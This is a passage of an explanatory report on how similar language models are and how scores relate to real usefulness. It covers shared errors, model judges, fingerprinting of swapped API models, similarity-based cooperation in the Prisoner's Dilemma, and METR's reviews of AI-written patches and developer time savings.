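Several features of a pair of models were associated with more shared errors. On the leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5 points. Accuracy mattered far more on HELM, where the same increase added about 14 points and a shared developer added only 2.

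Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

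### Fermi estimates and model families

A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 such problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2 and one 100 times too low has an error of −2.

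Averaging each model's errors on each problem over many attempts removes most of the randomness. The averaged errors correlated at 0.83 between models. A few problems with extremely large or small answers inflate that figure, and methods less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing this shared tendency still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

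Models from the same family were hardly more alike than others, with correlations of 0.833 and 0.825 (p = 0.36). This seems to conflict with the effect of developer and architecture on the leaderboard, but the two studies differ in several ways:

- Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they chose the same option. The Fermi correlation covers every problem and depends on the direction and size of the error. If a quantity is so large that nearly every model guesses too low, the correlation rises for all pairs, whatever their family.
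- The leaderboard includes many retrained versions of the same base models, which one would expect to share errors. The Fermi models are separate releases, mostly of different sizes.
- The leaderboard has 60,726 pairs of models and the Fermi study only 105, so a modest family effect could easily go unnoticed.

The Fermi result therefore doesn't show that family is irrelevant. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen compared which questions 15 recent models got right and wrong. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of benchmarks, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Family has some effect, but errors correlate nearly as strongly between models from different developers.

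### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

Geirhos and colleagues argued that models with similar inner workings make similar mistakes, so a model's mistakes can be evidence of how it works. But the test items could also cause the similarity.

Suppose that on every four-option item, three-quarters of the models that err choose the same wrong option, and an eighth choose each of the other two. If two models both err and choose independently, they would then give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Tempting wrong options could also explain why accurate models share more errors. A strong model can rule out the implausible options, and if only one plausible wrong option is left, any two strong models that err will choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

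Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong for giving it. If 3% of items have this fault, they make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but nearly a third of those of a model that scores 90%. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) warns that a popular wrong answer on a student test may likewise reflect a broken question rather than a shared misconception.

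Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the objection on the HELM and leaderboard data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each question and answer option, then measured the correlation between models that remained after accounting for difficulty. This correlation was much smaller than the original one, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

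That supports the objection, but the method can also hide real similarity. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no unexplained correlation. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies, which did better on some of the questions that had seemed hard. On the leaderboard, they also found two clusters of models that matched shared origins more closely than they matched overall accuracy or subject strengths.

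A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models avoids this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people, and treated disagreement among those people as a sign of difficulty. Nine models from seven families voted on the answers. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when it was measured on a finer scale. Still, a question that is easy for people can mislead language models in general, and two models can both get it wrong without working alike in other respects.

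Some shared errors come from habits unrelated to the question's content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and moved the options to different letters. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors depended on the letter of the right answer rather than on the question, mainly because one small model usually answered "A". After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

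Letter preferences don't explain all shared mistakes, though. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, using a test that allows for each model's letter preferences. All three Claude models shared more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than the test predicted, though for one of them the excess was not statistically significant. The test doesn't rule out tempting wrong options or faulty questions as causes of the excess.

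Faulty answer keys seem to explain little of the shared error in the Fermi study. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 problems on which the models agreed but were far from the official answer. They could check only four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by 5.3%.

Given these results, a high average rate of shared errors is weak evidence that models work alike. An unusually high rate for one pair, compared with other pairs on the same questions, is much better evidence, because tempting wrong options and errors in the answer key affect the other pairs too. The 99.87% rate for text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 is therefore far more suspicious than the 60% average.

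Researchers could improve the comparison by estimating how attractive each wrong option is. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 189 models and 31,554 items. Its method predicted unseen results better than methods that use only right and wrong marks, so a model's choice of wrong answer contains useful information.

### Models as judges

Shared errors, whatever their cause, matter when one model grades another's answers. If the grading model would have made the same mistake, it is likely to accept the wrong answer.

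Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without giving the judges an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to each judge separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

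Judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, partly because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation between similarity and marks to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Excluding the judge from a leaderboard therefore doesn't remove the bias. The experiment can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without changing its capability.

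Kim and colleagues used an even simpler judge, treating one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for all the others. Suppose Ash's answers are the key for Cedar, and the two give the same wrong answer on 20 of the 26 items that both get wrong. Cedar gains 20 marks but loses 14 on the items that it gets right and Ash gets wrong, so its score rises from 78% to 81%.

On real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were different. These errors make the gap between weak and strong models look too small. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against some known answers.

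### Training on a weaker model's answers

A strong model can improve by training on answers from a weaker one, even when some of them are wrong. Goel and colleagues expected this to work best when the two models make different mistakes, because the weaker model then knows things that the stronger one doesn't. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from four models with 1 to 3 billion, each of which had first been trained on the task. The averages over 15 language tasks were:

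| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on the true answers | 86.3% |
| Share of items that the supervisor or the model trained on true answers gets right | 89.2% |

Less similar pairs of models gained more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Adjusting for the accuracy gap between the models weakened the correlation to −0.35. The student correctly answered 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true answers got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of these correct answers could be luck.

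### Pooling answers

Asking several models and combining their answers helps only as far as their errors differ. If every pair of N answers has errors that correlate at ρ, the pool is worth

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

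On the Fermi problems, attempts by the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 attempts were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 attempts reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, while averaging 30 independent, unbiased attempts would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When copies of a model discussed their estimates, they came to agree, but their shared error barely changed. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But no mixed team did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

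Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a pool fails at once. As Chen points out, if the final answer has to come from one of the models, no method of choosing can help when they are all wrong. In one of Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 cases, the exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain, and some of the problems may be faulty.

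Choosing a second model from a different family may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiments, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdict, that share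 rose slightly.

Shared errors can also affect people who never see the models' answers. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been poor candidates for every firm.

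The results were different when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get a firm they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

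### What a score distance would have shown

The two worked pairs at the start of this section both have a score distance of 0, but their error consistency could be anywhere from −0.11 to 1 for the 90% pair and from −0.43 to 1 for the 70% pair. A large distance is more informative, since error consistency can't exceed 0.29 between a model at 90% and one at 60%. But even those two models could give the same wrong answer every time both are wrong.

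A score distance between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 would correctly be close to 0. But it would also be close to 0 between either of them and an unrelated model with the same accuracy, so it couldn't have shown that this pair was unusual.

In the judging example, assuming that the judge would favour the model with the closest score would probably have led to the wrong prediction. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, very likely scores above 46%, which is closer to Llama-3.1-70B's 51% than to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%, so the prediction would have been that it favours Llama.

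On the Fermi problems, the best model came within about a factor of three of the true answer 34% of the time, and the worst did so 12% of the time. Despite this wide gap, the models tended to err in the same direction on the same problems. The errors in single estimates from two different models had an average correlation of 0.59, so a second model's estimate added only about a quarter as much information as an independent estimate would have.

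## Measuring whether models write and act alike

Error consistency and similar measures only work on questions with an answer key. There is no key for most of what the accountancy firm gets from Ash and Cedar, such as the wording of a letter or the records a model opens before changing one. To compare models on such output, researchers measure the probability each model assigns to the same text, which actions it takes, and how its answers change when the prompt changes slightly.

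### The probabilities of a fixed set of texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a passage gives the probability that it would generate the passage. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses these probabilities to compare 1,018 open models on the same 10,000 passages of about 1,000 characters, taken from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The logarithm of a passage's probability is its log-likelihood, and a model's 10,000 log-likelihoods form its vector. The paper subtracts each model's average log-likelihood from its values, then calculates the Euclidean distance between any two models' vectors.

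This distance has a clearer meaning than a score distance, because its square is roughly proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let d be the log-likelihood of a text under model i minus its log-likelihood under model j. The KL divergence from i to j is the average of d over texts that model i writes. Estimating it directly means generating text with every model and scoring it with every other. The vectors avoid this work through an approximation:

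KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of d

The variance appears because probabilities add up to 1. The average of e⁻ᵈ over model i's texts equals the sum of model j's probabilities, which is 1. For small d, e⁻ᵈ is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d is about half the average of d². The average of d is therefore much smaller than the typical size of d, so the average of d² is almost the same as the variance of d. The 10,000 passages can be used in place of model i's own texts if both models are close to the distribution that the passages came from.

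Real models are often much further apart than this argument assumes. By this formula, Llama 3 8B and a medical version of it have a divergence of 139, which implies that d typically varies by about 17, when it should be well below 1. The approximation therefore needs to be checked against other estimates. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) estimated the divergences directly from responses that the models generated. The direct and approximate estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 across pairs of eight models and 0.83 across pairs of 24. The distances are therefore a good guide to which models are closer, but a weaker guide to how much closer they are.

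The vectors group models by family well. The nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B is another upload of the same model, and nine of its ten nearest neighbours have Llama 3 in their names. But the ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, a Google coding model, are all coding models from other developers, so the kind of text a specialised model was trained on can affect its position more than who made it. Even the closest of these neighbours is about twelve times as far from CodeGemma 2B, in KL divergence, as the medical model is from Llama 3 8B.

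The choice of passages also affects the distances. Adding more code would spread the coding models out and show finer differences between them. The method requires the probability a model assigns to text it didn't write, so both studies cover only models with public parameters.

### Predicting scores from text probabilities

The vectors can predict models' benchmark scores without the models being run on the benchmarks. For 996 of the models on the first map, a weighted sum of the log-likelihoods predicted the average of six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. Correlations for single benchmarks ranged from 0.935 to 0.972. Some of this accuracy may come from identifying related models, since many of the models are retrained copies of one another, and copies of the same model can appear in both the training and test data.

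Oyama and colleagues extended the method to 552 models and to pairs of prompts and responses, using the probability of each response given its prompt. On 97 held-out models, the correlations between predicted and actual scores were between 0.83 and 0.91 for four tasks and 0.59 for a fifth, a science quiz called OpenBookQA. Including the prompts improved the predictions only slightly, but it showed that changing a prompt shifts a model's vector in a regular way. Adding "Let's think step by step" and also repeating the prompt moved the vector by nearly the sum of the shifts from each change alone. Two models' vectors are therefore only comparable if they come from the same prompts in the same format.

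Scores don't determine the vectors, because countless different vectors give the same weighted sum. Accounting for 90% of the variation in the first map's vectors takes 42 dimensions, whereas Smola needed only two for the 57 subjects of MMLU. Models with equal scores can therefore differ in many ways in what they write.

### Optional steps in tool use

Agents that complete the same task often take the same steps because the task requires them. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude these steps when they compared 18 models on 150 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. The researchers treated a tool as mandatory for a task if all the successful models used it, and as optional if only some of them did.

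They turned each run into a graph. Each tool call is a node, and edges show which call followed which and which call used another's output. The similarity between two models is the average of three parts:

- how often they agree on using or skipping an optional tool;
- the cosine similarity of their habits in ordering calls, such as checking a record after changing it or retrying after an error;
- the cosine similarity of their habits in reusing results, such as how long a chain of dependent calls becomes.

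Separately, a language model rated how alike the agents' messages were from 1 to 5. The reference for all comparisons was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of results | Average | Wording (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
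| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 2.87 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resembles Claude Sonnet about as much as another Claude model does. Yang and colleagues also report that models from the same family are 5.9 points more alike than models from different families, but this figure comes from two same-family pairs and one mixed pair.

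Models that get the same result on a task can still differ in which optional tools they use. On tasks that both models completed, agreement on optional tools was 0.661 between Kimi and Claude but only 0.196 between GPT-5 and Claude. In one exchange request that all three completed, Claude and Kimi first looked the customer up by email, while GPT-5 went straight to a search by name and postcode. These agreement figures must have been calculated differently from those in the table, because GPT-5's were below 0.3 whether both models succeeded, both failed or only one succeeded, yet its overall figure is 71.3%. The comparison between pairs is more reliable than the exact values.

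Kimi's likeness to Claude could come from *distillation*, training one model on another's output. To test whether their measure detects this, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 of Claude's runs. By their measure, Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Under an ordinary graph comparison, which includes the mandatory steps, Qwen's similarity to both models rose by about the same amount (0.23 and 0.20), so this comparison couldn't distinguish copying Claude from getting better at the tasks.

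The experiment shows that distillation can produce this kind of likeness, but not that it did so for Kimi. Similar training data or design choices could have the same effect. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting about 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train a later model, Kimi K3.

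### Fingerprints from altered prompts

A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that identifies a model or its origin. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, build one from small changes to a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. They give a model 971 four-option questions, each in its original form and with 13 edits, such as an extra space, brackets around the option letters or the words "Please answer carefully". For each option and edit they record

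response = ln(probability after the edit / probability before it)

If an edit raises option B from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers C from 0.20 to 0.10, the responses are 0.18 and −0.69. The model still answers B, so comparing answers would miss the change. Each question yields 13 × 4 = 52 responses. For each pair of models, the method selects the 25 questions on which both respond most strongly and calculates the cosine similarity of their responses.

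Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 22 models, each with a documented parent, the model that developers had retrained or compressed to make it. The method identified all 22 parents, choosing from up to 19 candidates each time. When they instead counted how often two models chose the same option on the same questions and edits, they identified only 14. They also identified 14 when they used the size of the responses but not their direction.

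The perfect result comes from only 22 cases, so it is compatible with a true success rate of 85%. Using 100 questions instead of 25 lowered the number of correct matches to 19, and changing the order of the options lowered it to between 18 and 20. All the failures caused by reordering were in the Qwen family, which has many closely related models. The method also requires the probabilities of all four options, which many companies don't provide.

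### Detecting a swapped model

Many customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. They can't see which model replies, so a provider could charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. A customer might try to check for this by running a benchmark and comparing the score with the published one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that benchmark scores and generated text usually don't reveal when a model has been replaced with a compressed copy. On MMLU, five models and their 8-bit versions differed by less than half a point. On GSM8K, the gaps reached 3.8 points, but scores also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for one model. Classifiers that used writing to tell full and 8-bit versions apart were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than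 guessing.

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or swap only some of the replies. When every fifth reply came from an 8-bit version, a statistical comparison of the texts detected the swap no more often than it raised false alarms. Log-probabilities give a stronger signal, but the auditor needs a copy of the real model, and the provider has to report them.

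Even a completely different model can have a similar score. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at lower prices or in countries where the official service isn't available. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested eight models at three of the services. LLMmap, a text-based fingerprinting method, matched 11 of the 24 offerings to a model other than the one advertised.

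One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, so Zhang and colleagues ran both models on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 44.6% | 42.9% | 1.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 14.4% | 3.3% | 11.1 |

A customer who checked only GPQA would not have noticed a difference. Scores on AIME did differ, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems per run.

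In a trial with known models, LLMmap identified the model correctly 96% of the time. It found only 5 of the 22 parent models in Zeng and colleagues' test, but recognising a known model is easier than tracing an altered one to its source. Even so, some of the 11 mismatches it reported may be mistakes. It identified one "GPT-4o-mini" as GPT-4o and one "GPT-5-mini" as GPT-5, but a reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for.

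Newer methods are designed to ignore harmless differences in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a substitution measure of 0.53 for a different base model but 0.04 for the same model at a slightly different temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial swaps by adjusting for temperature, then counting the replies that are still improbable for the advertised model.

*KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint made from facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which facts they recall. The fingerprint detected all 155 test substitutions without a false alarm, and flagged 7 of 28 real offerings. Factual questions can identify a model if the auditor chooses them for that purpose and looks at the individual answers instead of the total score.

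### Alike in behaviour but far apart in score

The largest fall in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three resold versions as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the scores alone would suggest that the resellers had swapped the model. The resellers may have used different settings or a common supplier, or LLMmap may have missed a swap. Across all the offerings, a mismatched identity did not reliably predict a loss of accuracy.

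Models of different sizes can also write alike. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers identified which model wrote a text with about 98% accuracy across different models, but only about 80% for larger and smaller models from one series. Such models can still have very different benchmark scores. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 65% on GSM8K and Llama 3 70B scored 88%.

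Distillation can separate behaviour from ability even further. Taboga explains that a student model learns what its teacher does in situations the teacher reaches, but not how to recover from the student's own mistakes. If the student departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 1%, the two models choose the same action 99% of the time while the student stays on the path. The chance that the student leaves the path at least once is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. If it rarely recovers, it will fail most long tasks despite having copied nearly all of its teacher's behaviour. The formula shows how a large gap in scores could arise, but it doesn't estimate the gap's usual size, because it assumes that steps are independent and some departures do no harm.

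### How buyers substitute one model for another

If buyers treated models with similar scores as interchangeable, a new model would take customers from every rival near its level. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for this effect in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can switch easily between hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. The releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't visibly reduce use of the rivals Fradkin examined.

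Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 against $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without extended reasoning, against 72.9%). Popular coding and chat apps each used several models, which suggests that their users didn't think any one model was best for everything.

These patterns fit the idea that buyers see models in the same family as closer substitutes for each other than rival models with similar scores. But brand loyalty, or coding tools designed around Claude, would also produce them. The marketplace was also growing quickly, which could have hidden losses by rivals.

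Later data show that buyers do switch in large numbers. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Total use of these models still rose, so much of the fall in share came from faster growth in the use of other models. Taboga calls models with similar scores "imperfect substitutes", partly because they differ in style, caution and initiative. A large enough saving can outweigh such differences. For example, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

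### Agents that know how similar they are

Similarity can also affect how AI agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

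The calculation changes if the players tend to make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use b for the probability that the other player makes the same change as you. If both would otherwise defect and get 1, switching to cooperation gives you 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise:

expected payoff from switching = 2b

Switching is therefore the better choice when b is above one half. This argument is controversial because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. The argument therefore fails under causal decision theory, though it holds under evidential decision theory.

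Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar it was to the agent it was playing, using a score from 0% to 100%. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. With one, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, then stopped cooperating at higher scores.

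The source of the score hardly mattered. In a second experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five models which test the score came from, such as a science exam, a set of moral dilemmas, or random coin tosses and dice rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted the random scores, and they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

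Similarity scores from real tests varied with the test. Kundu and colleagues measured how often the five models gave the same answers. Similarity was low on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and the models then defected almost every time. It was high on personality questions and moral dilemmas, and they mostly cooperated. When the models instead judged their similarity to another model by reading its answers and reasoning, they rated it highly even on the hard exam, where their answers often differed.

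None of these scores measures b, the chance that the other player will make the same choice in this game. GPT-5.4 mini answered many of the moral and personality questions the same way as the other models, but it defected whatever score it received. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because the two are highly similar gets 0, and GPT-5.4 mini gets 3.

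## Test scores and usefulness in real work

Suppose the accountancy firm has chosen Cedar. It now wants to know how much of the work Cedar will get right and how much time that will save its staff. Cedar's benchmark scores come from fixed questions, fixed instructions and automatic marking, and the firm's work has none of these. Cedar may therefore do worse or better than its scores suggest.

### What changes between test and use

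| What changes | Why results may be worse in use | Why they may be better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of success | People also care about clarity, style and side effects | People accept correct answers that scoring code rejects |
| Wording of the request | Users leave out details that a test item would include | Users don't force the answer into a rigid format |
| Human user | Users may ignore good advice or follow bad advice | Users may notice mistakes and steer the model away from them |
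| Feedback and repeated attempts | Early mistakes can carry over into later steps | The model can correct its work or try again |
| Tasks | Real tasks may be longer than those in the test, or unlike them | Many everyday tasks are easier than benchmark items |

Vague requests and unfamiliar tasks can both greatly reduce an agent's pass rate. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents predict faults in industrial machines. Rewording the requests in the loose style of a machine operator cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. When the request format stayed the same, agents passed 84.1% of the tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of those about motors.

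A model is more likely to complete a task if it can try more than once. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. The real gain is smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a set of accounts that must balance but harder for tax advice.

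### AI-written code under human review

In March 2026, METR published a study in which human maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, took the place of SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to a program's code) that five models had written for the benchmark in Epoch AI's runs. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The patches were for three projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

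Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the automated test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or about a third after adjustment.

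A gap clearly exists, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68%, comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of about ±13 points, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one task. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests among the benchmark's hardest tasks, so the maintainers might have accepted somewhat more patches than METR assumed.

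For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards;
- damage to other parts of the program;
- failure to fix the original problem.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

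Maintainers' fussiness about style explains at most part of the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By this measure, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual level. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was smaller, at 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR therefore draws no firm conclusion about the trend.

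METR also doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with code quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old problems whose accepted solutions they might have recognised. The study covers one benchmark, one harness and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

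### Time saved by developers

Even a model that often produces acceptable work may not save time, because people have to write requests and check the results. Let T be the time a task takes by hand, r the time needed to instruct the model and check its work, and q the chance that the work is usable. If the person starts again whenever it isn't, then

average time with AI = r + (1 − q)T

AI saves time only if q, the share of patches that are usable, is greater than r/T, where r is the time spent instructing and checking the model and T is the time the task takes by hand. Suppose r is 20 minutes and T is 60. If 58% of patches are usable, the average time with AI is 45 minutes. If only 23% are usable, it is 66 minutes, which is 10% longer than working by hand. This calculation assumes that an unusable patch saves no time, although a partly correct one can still help. Even so, it shows how using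 a model with a respectable test score can take longer than working by hand.

METR found such a loss in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

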